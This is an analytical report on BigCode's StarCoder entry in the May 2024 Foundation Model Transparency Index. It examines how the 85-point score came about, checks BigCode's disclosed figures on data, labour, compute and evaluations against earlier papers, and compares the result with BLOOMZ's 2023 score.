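# BigCode's StarCoder Transparency Report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index of May 2024

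## The index, the StarCoder model and how the report was made

In May 2024, a Stanford-led research team gave BigCode 85 points out of 100 for how much it had disclosed about StarCoder, its AI model that writes computer code. That was the highest score among the 14 developers in that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index.

StarCoder's developer is BigCode, a research collaboration led jointly by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow. BigCode's score is based on a transparency report, which contains its answers to 100 questions about StarCoder alongside the graders' decisions. The report is publicly available as *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), from the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), the Stanford group that runs the index.

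### What the index measures

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, is a large AI model that is trained on a great deal of data and then adapted to many uses by its developer or others. By 2023 some of the companies that build these models had become secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, the hardware and how the company had put together the training data. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this opacity by scoring 10 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency, each worth one point.

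The indicators fall into three groups. The 32 upstream indicators cover what went into building a model, such as training data, computing power, energy, and data labour, which is the paid or volunteer work of labelling and cleaning data. The 33 model indicators cover the model's size and architecture, tests of its abilities and potential harms, and model-level mitigations, which are changes to the model, rather than to its training data, meant to reduce a risk. The 35 downstream indicators cover distribution and use, including the licence, the usage policy, and the number of people the model affects.

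Each indicator has a written standard. For model size, a developer has to state the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) to at least one significant figure. There are no half points, and in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) repeat the previous year's admission that the graders were "quite generous" and usually rounded up. A developer that trains on its own machines but does not say so loses the point for hardware ownership, even if the answer seems obvious. Developers can often earn a point by disclosing that they don't do something, so a company that reports paying its data workers nothing gets the point for wages. A developer with poor practices can therefore score highly if it discloses them.

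For the first index, published in 2023 (v1.0), the researchers followed a fixed protocol to search documents that were public as of 15 September 2023. They scored what they found and gave the companies two weeks to object. The average score was 37 points and the highest was 54. The 2024 index (v1.1) kept the same 100 indicators and standards but required developers to submit reports addressing every indicator. Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons for the change: a web search can miss documents, direct answers leave graders less to guess, and companies take over the work of collecting evidence from the researchers.

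The new method also let developers add facts that they had never published. The reports mark each of these as a new disclosure, and developers supplied them for 16.6 indicators on average. These disclosures account for 14.2 points of the 2024 average score of 58, so a good part of the rise since 2023 came from information that developers disclosed because they were asked for it.

One weakness of self-reporting is that the graders now score a zero if a developer overlooks something in its own documentation, whereas in 2023 the researchers several times found evidence in company documents that the companies themselves did not think sufficient. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, the researchers also question whether making information public really counts as transparency if a systematic and laborious search fails to find it, but they leave the question open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency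 Index* (2025) was the third edition, in which the average score fell back to 40.

### BigCode and StarCoder

BigCode began with a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, which sells software for running large organisations, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models and datasets. They were inspired by BigScience, an earlier open collaboration led by Hugging Face. The two companies signed a research agreement, announced the project on 26 September 2022 and invited other researchers to join if they had a professional research background and time to give. The main account of the project, *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), comes from its own members and describes how BigCode was run, funded and governed.

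By 4 May 2023, BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees for the duration of the project, and that volunteers contributed at least as much again. Anyone in the community could join a working group, but a steering committee led by de Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face ran the project and broke ties.

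Openness was one of BigCode's aims from the start, a year before the index existed. BigCode complained in the Governance Card that researchers working on code models seldom had full insight into how others had built theirs, which hindered outside accountability and kept all but a few rich laboratories out of the field. One example was code-cushman-001, the OpenAI model that BigCode set out to match, which outsiders could use only through a paid online service. A project with these aims would have produced much of the documentation that earns points on the index even if no one had been scoring it.

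BigCode introduced its first product, The Stack, in October 2022. It is a public collection of source code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, and includes only code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions. A small trial model, SantaCoder, followed in December. Between January and April 2023, BigCode trained StarCoderBase, a much larger model with 15.5 billion parameters. Its training data was one trillion tokens (words or fragments of words and code) from version 1.2 of The Stack. BigCode then trained StarCoderBase on a further 35 billion tokens of Python code to produce StarCoder, and announced both models on 4 May 2023.

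Anyone can download StarCoder's weights, that is, its trained parameters, after sharing contact details and accepting the OpenRAIL-M licence. The licence allows free commercial use but forbids a list of uses, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version of it must impose the same or similar restrictions. A model with downloadable weights counts as open-weight even if its makers keep the training data and code secret, but BigCode also published StarCoder's processed training data and development code. The Stack has its own terms of use, and only the project's stewards can access the original 102 terabytes from which they filtered the 6.4 terabytes of version 1.2.

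The index counts BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow as one developer. BigCode is not a company, but it was eligible because two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, backed it. The researchers otherwise considered only companies, and left out the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, two non-commercial developers that they describe as often leading in various types of transparency. BigCode therefore ranked first in a field limited to commercial developers, which excluded some of its most obvious rivals in openness.

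### From first contact to publication

The index team wrote to the leadership of 19 companies in December 2023 and January 2024. Fourteen agreed to take part, while 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI did not file reports. An earlier announcement, Stanford CRFM's *Plans for v1.1 of the Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gives the number of companies as 18 in one place and 17 in another, and lists an April launch. The figures in the final paper supersede it.

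Developers submitted their reports in February 2024. Two of BigCode's answers, both citing usage counts from the Hugging Face website, are dated 12 February. In March two researchers independently scored every answer from every developer, a total of 1,400 decisions. They agreed on 85.3% of them and settled the other 206 by discussion. In April the developers received their scored reports and could contest individual decisions by email and in video meetings. They could also submit new information to gain a point they had been denied. The reports were published in May, after each developer had "validated and approved" its own (Stanford CRFM, 2024).

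The published text is thus the result of a negotiation and differs from what BigCode first submitted. For every indicator, the report gives the question, the score, BigCode's answer, the scoring standard, references, a justification for the score, and a yes or no on whether the disclosure is new. It includes answers that didn't earn a point, usually with the graders' objection next to them, so a reader can disagree with the grading. But in many entries the justification is only "Not disclosed", even where BigCode got the point. Apart from the two dated answers, the report also doesn't show what BigCode wrote in February and what it added in April.

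The index team reasoned that developers know their own models best, and this mostly looks right for BigCode. The 2024 paper thanks seven people from BigCode and its two companies for their engagement, and five of them (de Vries, von Werra, Sean Hughes, Yacine Jernite and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis) also co-wrote the Governance Card. But whoever drafted the answer on human labour wrote "I assume this was a volunteering effort" about one group of data annotators, so someone without first-hand knowledge did at least some of the answering from published papers.

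There was also a link to BigCode on the graders' side, as Shayne Longpre, one of the 2024 paper's seven authors, had worked on BigCode-affiliated projects in 2023. The paper discloses this under what it calls a deliberately expansive view of conflicts of interest. Each answer had two graders and the standards were published, so one author's past work is unlikely to have changed the total score much. A bigger limitation is that the graders judged whether an answer met the standard, but no step in the timeline called for testing the answers against the model or its data.

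### The choice of StarCoder

Most developers have several models and document some better than others, so the index scores each developer only on its flagship model. In 2023 the researchers chose the flagship, based on which model seemed most prominent or most capable. For 2024 they let developers choose, to avoid disputes, and asked them to consider the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its impact on society. Bommasani and colleagues admit that a developer might choose its most transparent model to raise its score, and that they do not have enough insight into a company to tell.

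If BigCode alone is the developer, there were few models to choose from. By early February 2024 it had released two generations of models, and SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, was much smaller than StarCoder. ServiceNow had also built commercial products on adapted versions of StarCoder.

The 2023 index scored Hugging Face as a developer, using BLOOMZ, a language model from the BigScience collaboration. StarCoder had been public for four months by then, so the researchers could have chosen it instead. Their choice probably affected the score. BLOOMZ was a modified version of an earlier model, BLOOM, which BigScience had documented in unusual detail, but Bommasani and colleagues found in 2023 that some of this documentation had not carried over to BLOOMZ. For example, the makers had reported on the wider environmental impact of BLOOM but not on the additional impact of turning it into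 BLOOMZ, so Hugging Face did not get that point.

In Stanford's results, Hugging Face's score rose from 53 to 85 points in the seven months between the two editions. The model, the group of organisations behind it and the way of collecting evidence also changed, so the increase is weak evidence that Hugging Face itself became more open.

StarCoder2, the successor to StarCoder, came out in the same month as the report's first draft. ServiceNow (2024) announced it on 28 February 2024, while Epoch AI's *StarCoder 2 15B*, an entry in a database of AI models, gives 20 February. Both dates are after 12 February, so StarCoder was still BigCode's newest public model when BigCode wrote at least those two answers, and the rules allowed BigCode to choose it. But BigCode must have known that a replacement was close, and StarCoder2 was out by the time the graders started work in March.

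StarCoder was easier to score well with than its successor, StarCoder2, though there is no sign that BigCode kept to the older model for that reason. Some indicators cover third-party evaluations of a model's capabilities and risks, or the number of applications that depend on it. StarCoder had been in use for nine months when StarCoder2 was released in February 2024, and the new model had no such history. StarCoder's 85 points also can't be carried over to StarCoder2, because most of the upstream questions would have needed new answers. StarCoder2 had a third corporate partner, the chipmaker Nvidia, and according to SiliconANGLE's *StarCoder2 AI code generator released with support for 619 programming languages* (2024), it was trained using a new dataset more than seven times as large as the old one.

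## What BigCode disclosed about StarCoder

The graders did not test BigCode's answers against the model, but readers can check many of the numbers in those answers against each other and against BigCode's earlier publications. Most of these numbers are consistent. The clearest error is BigCode's figure for the time it took to build StarCoder, which is about 17 times too high, although a roughly correct figure was already public.

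Most of the facts come from the Governance Card and the model's technical paper, *StarCoder* (2023), by Raymond Li, Loubna Ben Allal and colleagues.

### Training data

BigCode reports 783 GB of training data, or about 250 billion tokens, with code in 86 programming languages. The data also includes 54 GB of GitHub issues (discussions of bugs and requests), 32 GB of commits (records of changes to code) and 13 GB of notebooks that mix code with text. StarCoderBase trained on one trillion tokens, so it must have gone through the data about four times. Li and colleagues give a total of 815 GB, which includes 64 GB of commits. They used only half of those commits in training, which accounts for the 32 GB difference.

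All of this came from public GitHub repositories in The Stack. In *The Stack*, the paper introducing that collection, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that openness about training data matters because of the legal disputes over training commercial models on open-source code, and that even if the law allows the practice, it is worth asking whether it fits society's ethical values. In response, BigCode kept only code under permissive licences and let programmers withdraw theirs.

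BigCode's documents contradict each other on what those licences require. Hughes and colleagues write in the Governance Card that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause, because it could not guarantee that the model would credit the original programmers. But in the same card they tell anyone who downloads The Stack to obey attribution clauses. BigCode also warns in its model card, the page that accompanies the StarCoder download, that the model can reproduce training code word for word and that the code's licence might require attribution. The warning is more believable, because even the MIT licence, one of the most common permissive licences, requires users to keep the author's copyright notice. In the transparency report, BigCode says only that the licences "may have requirements for downstream users".

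Programmers can use an online tool, Am I in The Stack, to see whether the collection includes their repositories and ask BigCode to remove them. Only 44 people had opted out when BigCode processed the data for StarCoder. That is weak evidence that everyone else agreed, because the tool launched in November 2022 and the deadline for this version was 9 February 2023. BigCode also held interviews and workshops with 50 people, and none wanted to opt out, but many of them were researchers and community managers who had come to events about data rights. Some who opted out told BigCode that it should have asked for permission first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. Opting out also doesn't remove copies of the code from other people's repositories.

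To remove personal information, BigCode trained a detector called StarPII and replaced what it found with placeholders. One answer in the transparency report lists usernames and ID numbers among the things StarPII detects, while another lists only names, email addresses, IP addresses, keys and passwords. BigCode removed only the items on the shorter list from the code. It left ID numbers in because human annotators had labelled them unreliably, and usernames because only 52% of what the detector flagged as usernames were correct. In GitHub issues, BigCode replaced participants' usernames with numbers.

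Hughes and colleagues report that the detector had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms, of 90%. Its score for passwords was lower, at 82%, because although it found 96% of the real passwords, 29% of what it flagged as passwords were something else. Li and colleagues acknowledge that StarCoder may still produce personal information. They also removed 654 files that a scanner had identified as unsafe, and say that The Stack may contain malicious code that the scanner missed.

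Anyone can download the processed training data, and two tools can search it. The faster one stores compact fingerprints of 50-character strings and takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data. Because it can report false matches, a user can check its results with the second tool, a full search index that finds the original file and repository. A programmer can use these tools to check whether StarCoder has copied someone's code. Outsiders can also use them to test BigCode's claims about the data, but they have no such way to test its claims about wages or electricity.

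### The people who labelled the data

To train StarPII, Hugging Face paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark personal information in 12,000 samples of code. It hired them through Toloka, an online platform for small paid tasks. The workers received $39,000 in total, and Toloka waived its fees. BigCode says it chose Toloka after finding that most other providers would not give enough information or guarantees about workers' pay.

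The average worker completed 206 tasks in 3.1 hours and earned about $27. For 1,399 workers, that comes to about $37,800, which is close to $39,000 given the rounding. The average worker therefore earned about $8.70 an hour, more than the $7.30 rate BigCode says it set. BigCode does not explain the difference.

BigCode chose an hourly wage of $7.30 to stay above the US federal minimum of $7.25. It accepted workers only from countries where $7.30 had at least the purchasing power of $16.50 in the United States, the figure it gives for the highest state minimum wage at the time. This gave the workers decent purchasing power by American standards, while Hugging Face paid no more than about 44% of the hourly rate it would have needed to offer the same in the United States.

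Another 18 people from the BigCode community checked the quality of the code. Each went through 50 to 100 files to see whether they looked like normal code written by humans, and BigCode used their judgements to set its filters. BigCode published their names, but not which countries they live in.

### Computing power, energy and time

BigCode trained StarCoderBase on 512 Nvidia A100 chips, a type of graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. The training took 320,256 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. At an average of 280 watts per chip, this gives

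320,256 hours × 0.28 kW = 89,672 kWh.

Li and colleagues then multiply by 1.2 to allow for cooling and other overheads, and by 0.155 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh for the local grid. The result is 16.7 tonnes, and further training on Python adds about 0.6 tonnes. The arithmetic is right, but the 89,672 kWh that BigCode reports as its energy use excludes both the overheads and the Python training. Including them brings the total to about 111,000 kWh.

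The report also cites the Governance Card's comparison of two data centres, ServiceNow's in Montreal and the one where Hugging Face trained StarCoder. Hughes and colleagues use the same overhead factor of 1.2 for both, so the comparison does not show whether one is more efficient. The difference in carbon emissions is large, however. Electricity in Montreal produces 0.029 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, so by the same method, training StarCoderBase there would have caused about 3 tonnes of emissions. BigCode had originally planned to train its large model on ServiceNow's cluster.

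BigCode names Hugging Face as the owner of the training hardware. This is doubtful, because the emissions calculation places the chips in a region of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Hugging Face probably rented them from Amazon.

One new number in the report is the total computation, which BigCode gives as 8.46 × 10²² operations. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For StarCoderBase this gives

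6 × 15.5 billion × 1 trillion = 9.3 × 10²²,

or 9.6 × 10²² with the Python stage. BigCode's number is 9 to 12% lower. It doesn't say how it arrived at it or whether it counted the Python stage, but the size is about right. It also fits the GPU-hours, since it implies that the chips ran at a little under a quarter of their maximum speed, which is plausible.

The other new number, the time BigCode took to build the model, is wrong. BigCode reported 11,208 hours, which is 467 days. For a May 2023 release, work would have had to start in January 2022, eight months before BigCode announced the project. And 320,256 GPU-hours spread over 512 chips is only 26 days.

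BigCode's model card for StarCoder explains the mistake. It lists 320,256 GPU-hours for the main training and 11,208 GPU-hours for the Python stage. So BigCode reported the chip time for the last and shortest stage as the time for the whole project, and the graders accepted the answer. On 512 chips, the main training would have lasted about 26 days and the Python stage about 22 hours, for a total of about 27 days. In slides from August 2023, the StarCoder paper's first author had already given a training time of 24 days (Li, 2023). The gap between 24 and 26 days may be due to the few restarts that the paper mentions.

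### The model and its tests

StarCoder can continue code or fill in a gap in the middle of it, and can take in up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Li and colleagues tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, and measured how often it solved a problem on the first attempt. They compared it with BigCode's original target, code-cushman-001, and with code-davinci-002, a much larger OpenAI model. A third test, DS-1000, uses 1,000 data science problems that are more realistic.

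| Test | StarCoder | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.6% | 33.5% | 45.9% |
| MBPP | 52.7% | 45.9% | 60.3% |
| DS-1000 | 26.0% | 18.1% | not given |

BigCode reached its goal, though only barely on HumanEval. Li and colleagues call HumanEval and MBPP simple puzzles that don't represent the code most programmers write.

BigCode ran the safety tests on StarCoderBase, not on StarCoder, a weakness that the transparency report doesn't mention. In a test of scenarios that invite security flaws, 40% of StarCoderBase's valid completions contained the flaw in question, compared with 42% for code-cushman-001. In a test of social bias, it preferred the stereotyped version of a sentence 55.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. A classifier flagged 0.42% of StarCoderBase's responses to 10,000 provocative prompts as toxic.

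These results may be close to StarCoder's, because the two models differ only in the extra Python training that StarCoder received. But that training changed the model's behaviour in places. On one set of Ruby programming problems, the success rate fell from 17% for StarCoderBase to 1% for StarCoder. BigCode should at least have said which model it tested.

The report also repeats the paper's stated limitation that BigCode evaluated the model only in English. This understates the evaluation, because the same paper gives StarCoder's results on coding questions in Spanish, Japanese and Russian.

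For the index, BigCode added two examples of bad output. Asked to list the US states from smallest to biggest, StarCoder listed them alphabetically. Given the start of a sentence claiming that men are more valuable than something, it filled in women, children and pets, and justified the claim by saying that men are more likely to have a higher income. Anyone with the model can try to reproduce these outputs, which give a non-specialist a better idea of the problem than a bias score does.

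### Licence, products and contact with government

BigCode explained in the report how it would enforce the licence's bans on uses such as creating malware. People who suspect a violation can write to BigCode by email or on its public pages. BigCode would then consider what action to take and tell the user which part of the licence they had allegedly broken, and the user could appeal through the same channels. BigCode describes this process in general terms and doesn't say how many violations it has found. It also has limited power to act, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. Li and colleagues write that it is "nearly impossible to retract" a model once its weights are out.

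The best-documented commercial use of StarCoder is in ServiceNow's products. The company adapted StarCoder into one model that turns text into code and another that writes summaries, and both power its Now Assist product. BigCode quotes ServiceNow telling investors that the text-to-code feature had raised its "developer innovation speed" by 52%, but doesn't say how the company measured this. BigCode also reports that on 12 February 2024, the Hugging Face website showed 18,712 downloads in the previous month and 118 applications hosted on the site.

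BigCode reports only one contact with a government body, a meeting with the European Parliament's Innovation Lab on 1 February 2022. The year must be wrong, since BigCode did not announce the project until September 2022. BigCode copied the date from the Governance Card, where Hughes and colleagues list the meeting after events of December 2022 and cite a Twitter post about it. The post's ID is higher than those of posts from December 2022, and Twitter's IDs rise over time, so the meeting took place in 2023. The card has the same error in its date for version 1.2 of The Stack, March 2022, which is seven months before the first version came out.

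### New facts and old documents

Stanford CRFM's published report marks 16 of BigCode's answers as new disclosures, close to the average for all developers. Most are about policy.

| Subject | New answers | What BigCode disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and time | 2 | 8.46 × 10²² operations; 11,208 hours |
| Risks | 1 | Examples of false and sexist output |
| Reducing risks | 2 | Removal of malicious code from the data; tools for tracing copied code |
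| Trustworthiness | 2 | Coding test results; tests in Meta's Code Llama paper |
| Detecting the model's output | 1 | No way to do so |
| Enforcing the licence | 3 | How to report violations, what users are told, how to appeal |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 3 | No separate policy; the licence lists forbidden uses |
| Withdrawing old versions | 1 | No policy, because the weights are public |
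| Government inquiries | 1 | The European Parliament meeting |

About half of these answers rest mainly on older material. The StarCoder paper had already described the removal of malicious code, the tracing tools and the coding tests, and the licence already listed the forbidden uses. The answer about government contact quotes the Governance Card and adds only that there had been no other request. The label can also be wrong in the other direction. The report marks BigCode's answer on distribution channels as not new, although that answer cites the 2024 index itself as its source.

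Some of the new information reached StarCoder's users through the model card, which now gives the GPU-hours, the number of operations and an address for appeals, and states that there is no detection method. None of this appears on BigCode's otherwise very similar card for StarCoderBase, which gives only the 24 days of training, so BigCode probably added it to the StarCoder card for the index. On 21 March 2024, while the graders were scoring the answers, lvwerra (2024), evidently Leandro von Werra, made an edit to the card titled *Update README.md*. It added two lines and removed one, which is exactly the change needed to add the GPU-hours and the number of operations.

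For everything else, the report mainly points readers to earlier documents. About a third of the 100 answers link to the StarCoder paper, and about a dozen link to the Governance Card. Some answers contain no facts beyond the reference. When asked for the model's size, for example, BigCode only named a section of the paper, and the figure of 15.5 billion parameters appears in the graders' justification. Someone who wants to know what the annotators earned or which chips BigCode used can still use the report to find the right document without reading all of them.

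But a reader who relies on the report also gets any errors or outdated information in those documents. For the number of people in the project, BigCode refers to the Governance Card, which counted 675 participants in May 2023. By the month BigCode filed its answers, the community had grown to more than 1,100, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the paper on the next model.

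## How the report earned 85 points and lost 15

StarCoder earned all 32 upstream points, 25 of the 33 model points and 28 of the 35 downstream points. The total is inexact, because five more plain sentences from BigCode could have raised it to 90 and a stricter reading of the criteria could have lowered it to about 79, with no change to the model or its data.

The graders initially agreed on 85.3% of all scores. This shows that the criteria did guide them, since two people awarding points at random to a little over half of the answers would agree only about half the time. But they disagreed on 206 scores, an average of about 15 per developer, which is also the number of points StarCoder lost. Stanford CRFM does not mark the disputed answers in the published report, so readers can't tell which of BigCode's scores the graders initially disagreed on.

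### The 15 lost points

BigCode lost five points on model-level mitigations. It answered that it had removed malicious files from the training data, and that it offers tools that compare generated code with that data. The graders called the second answer useful, but they counted both measures as work on the data, which the upstream indicators already cover. BigCode didn't answer the other three questions, on whether it had evaluated its mitigations, whether outsiders could repeat the evaluations and whether third parties could run their own. It could hardly have answered them without a model-level mitigation to evaluate, so it lost all five points for lack of one.

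BigCode lost another two points on tests of trustworthiness. It submitted its coding results and argued that a good score on HumanEval implies a model that is easier to explain and debug. It also cited the truthfulness and toxicity tests in Meta's Code Llama paper. The graders rejected both answers, writing that there are no rigorous trustworthiness evaluations for code models. BigCode's argument about HumanEval is weak, since that test only measures whether the code works. But if the graders are right, no code model can earn these two points, whatever its developer discloses. Their own criterion also includes tests of reliability or calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), and researchers can measure both for code.

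The point for demonstrating limitations would have been easier to win. BigCode referred to three appendices of the StarCoder paper, in almost the same words it had used for demonstrating capabilities. The graders accepted the appendices as a demonstration of capabilities but not of limitations. BigCode's report included a better example, the list of US states in the wrong order, but BigCode had entered it under risks.

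The remaining seven points concern use, impact and redress. BigCode wrote "Not disclosed" for the market sectors, the number of people and the countries that StarCoder affects. For usage statistics, it gave download counts and ServiceNow's claim about faster developers, which the graders did not consider a meaningful summary. It gave download counts again when asked how it monitors use, and the graders replied that these don't track what people do with the model. BigCode nearly said, but did not state explicitly, that it offers no access to usage data and no redress for harm.

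No developer scored on four of the impact indicators, so BigCode's losses there did not put it behind any competitor.

### Points for saying no

A developer can earn a point with an explicit "no" on more than 20 of the 100 indicators. BigCode did so several times. It reported that it had not augmented its training data, for example by adding synthetic code, and that it had no way to detect StarCoder's output. It also got the point for a deprecation policy by explaining that it had none because the weights are public. That criterion makes an explicit exception for open weights.

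On five other indicators, BigCode missed a point that a plain "no" would have earned.

| Indicator | BigCode's answer | Statement that would have earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Describing mitigations | Removal of malicious code from the data | We do not mitigate the model's risks |
| Demonstrating mitigations | Tools for tracing copied code | We do not mitigate the model's risks |
| Access to usage data | Download counts are public; there is nothing else to share | We do not share usage data |
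| Monitoring | Download counts | We do not monitor use |
| Redress | The licence limits liability | We have no redress mechanism |

These statements would have to be true, and most of them probably were. BigCode told companies that deploy StarCoder to add their own safety layer, which suggests that it had not built one into the model. It also can't see what people do with downloaded copies. But Hugging Face hosts a public demo and ServiceNow sells products based on StarCoder, and either company may monitor how people use its own offering. BigCode would have had to answer separately for downloaded copies, the demo and the products.

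The rule gives its oddest result in the mitigation rows. BigCode got no points there for describing tools that programmers can use, but a developer that said it did nothing to mitigate risks would have got two. The rule makes more sense for a detector or a redress mechanism, because readers who are told that none exists can stop looking for one.

The graders did not apply this standard evenly. They wrote that the limit on liability implied there might be no redress, but that this was "not sufficiently clear". When asked which model behaviours it permits or forbids, BigCode replied that it had no separate policy and pointed to the licence's list of forbidden uses. The graders gave BigCode the point, although that list restricts people rather than the model and BigCode did not say that the model's behaviour was unrestricted.

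### Where the graders were generous

The index team has admitted that it usually rounded up, and at least six of StarCoder's points look doubtful under the published criteria.

Two of these points are for testing the risk of deliberate misuse. The first criterion requires evaluations of several misuse risks, such as fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. BigCode cited one benchmark, Asleep at the Keyboard, the test for security flaws described in the previous section. The graders awarded the point, and a second one because outsiders can repeat the test, although both criteria call for multiple evaluations. The benchmark probably doesn't measure misuse, since it checks whether a model writes insecure code for an ordinary programmer, which is closer to accidental harm than to a deliberate attack.

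A third point is for demonstrating risks. The criterion calls for examples of malicious as well as careless use, but neither the misordered states nor the sexist completion involves a malicious user. The fourth is for environmental effects other than carbon emissions, such as the use of water or metals. The graders reasoned that BigCode's comparison of two data centres shows which is more efficient, but the overhead figures for the two centres are identical.

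The last two lost points were for the time and computation needed to run the model on a specified task. BigCode linked to a public leaderboard but did not specify a task, hardware or any figures. The leaderboard may have included the figures, but the graders did not record any. By contrast, when BigCode answered the question about learning objectives with remarks on privacy and licensing, the graders found a description of the model and its training in the StarCoder paper and awarded the point on that basis.

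Their reasoning is hard to check elsewhere, because the justification next to 47 of the 85 awarded points, including 27 of the 28 downstream points, reads "Not disclosed". The website probably just shows this phrase when a field is empty, but most of the score still has no explanation.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, the July 2024 version of the index paper, wrongly says that BigCode used no outside data labour, even though BigCode reported using 1,399 Toloka workers. The mistake did not affect the score, since BigCode got all seven points for data labour, but it shows that the paper's summary of a developer can't replace the developer's own report.

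None of this is evidence that BigCode received special treatment, though one index author declared past work on BigCode-affiliated projects. If the graders were equally generous to everyone, the rounding inflated all the totals and had less effect on the ranking. Determining whether they were more generous to BigCode would require comparing all 14 reports answer by answer.

### The critique of the first index

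In October 2023, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron had already raised some of these problems in a long critique of the first index, published on the blog of the non-commercial developer EleutherAI. They disclosed that they or their institutions had worked on BLOOMZ, Hugging Face's model in that index.

The critics' main objection was that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. A company that runs its model as an online service can see, count and ban users, but the makers of a downloadable research model can't. The critics counted more than ten questions that do not apply to such a model, and at least seven points on licensing that they thought the graders had wrongly withheld from BLOOMZ. They also complained that releasing the weights and the training data, which they consider the most fundamental forms of transparency, earned only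 three points out of 100. They gave BLOOMZ 85 points, compared with the official 53.

The score of 85 calls for some caution because the critics who gave it had ties to the project they were scoring. An earlier version of their text, published by Lambert (2023) in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, put the score at 87. It also complained that BLOOMZ had lost points for not revealing where its data workers lived and what they earned. But Bommasani and colleagues had given BLOOMZ six of the seven points for data labour (86%), so it can't have lost points for both. The corrected version omits that passage.

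The critics quote two replies from the index team. The team said it would give the point on user data to any developer that states it does not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to foresee everything they might have to disclaim. The team also listed six indicators that reward releasing open weights, including the ones for version numbers, a change log and a deprecation policy. The critics responded that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned all but one of the six.

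The index team had already conceded in its 2023 launch post, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, that many indicators are easier for closed models to satisfy, because a company that controls access to its model can more easily share information about how people use it. The team added that open developers had still scored higher overall.

StarCoder is a good test of the critique because, like BLOOMZ, it is a downloadable model from a research collaboration, and the two have similar licences. The new procedure largely met the objection about licensing. BLOOMZ had earned one of the five points for usage policy, while StarCoder earned all five, plus all three for rules on the model's behaviour. BigCode did this mostly by explaining how its licence applied to each question, and six of the eight answers were new. BigCode also had the questions in front of it, so it didn't have to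 anticipate them.

But the same answers support another of the critics' warnings, that developers could earn points by writing a little text for every item on the list. BigCode answered two of the questions about model behaviour with the same paragraph, word for word, and got a point for each.

The objection about impact still holds, at least partly. StarCoder earned one of the seven impact points, as BLOOMZ had, and the index team refused developers' requests to mark indicators as not applicable. BigCode could have earned two of the six lost points by stating that it had no monitoring and no redress. The other four required knowing who uses StarCoder and where, which BigCode can't know for most downloaded copies.

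Even so, BigCode could have tried to provide this information, since the criteria accept vague or incomplete summaries and ServiceNow presumably knows which industries its own customers work in. Open release can't be the whole explanation either, because no developer disclosed enough to earn some of the lost points, including companies that run their models as online services.

The StarCoder report is evidence against one of the critics' smaller objections and for another. The critics worried that asking about detectors would tempt developers to oversell methods that don't work, but BigCode got that point by saying it had no detector. The critics also objected that there are no agreed tests of trustworthiness for language models, and the graders gave nearly the same reason for withholding two points from StarCoder.

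### From 53 to 85

The 32-point rise from BLOOMZ to StarCoder reflects both a new model and a new procedure. The table below compares their points, with BLOOMZ's converted from the percentages that Bommasani and colleagues published. The last column counts the StarCoder points that came from new disclosures.

| Group of indicators | Available | BLOOMZ, 2023 | StarCoder, 2024 | From new disclosures |
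|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Computing power and environment | 7 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Data | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Usage policy | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Distribution | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Feedback | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Data labour | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Capabilities | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Methods, model basics and model access | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Model-level mitigations | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impact | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
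| All others | 24 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 85 | 12 |

Of the 16 answers marked as new, 12 earned a point. Without them StarCoder would have had 73 points, so the new procedure accounts for roughly 12 of the 32 points. Some of the "new" answers rest on older documents, so a diligent searcher might have found the information behind a few of those points anyway. The average developer gained slightly more points from new disclosures than BigCode did.

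The other 20 points are harder to divide. About ten of them concern risks and computing power, and these are the most likely to reflect a real difference between the models. BigCode had published energy figures and safety tests in the StarCoder paper, whereas some of BLOOM's documentation had not carried over to BLOOMZ.

But the procedure probably helped here too. According to EleutherAI, BLOOMZ lost the point for hardware ownership even though its paper names the owner. In 2024, a developer could point the graders to the right page. If the critics' own score of 85 for BLOOMZ were correct, the new model would explain none of the rise. That score is unlikely to be correct, given their stake in the result, but it means the change of model can plausibly explain at most 20 points.

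Results from the following year fit the idea that self-reporting raises scores. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that prepared their own reports scored above the average. This is weak evidence, because companies that agree to write a report may already be more open. A more informative test would be to score BLOOMZ from a report by its makers, or StarCoder from a public search alone.

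## What comparisons and outside checks show about open developers

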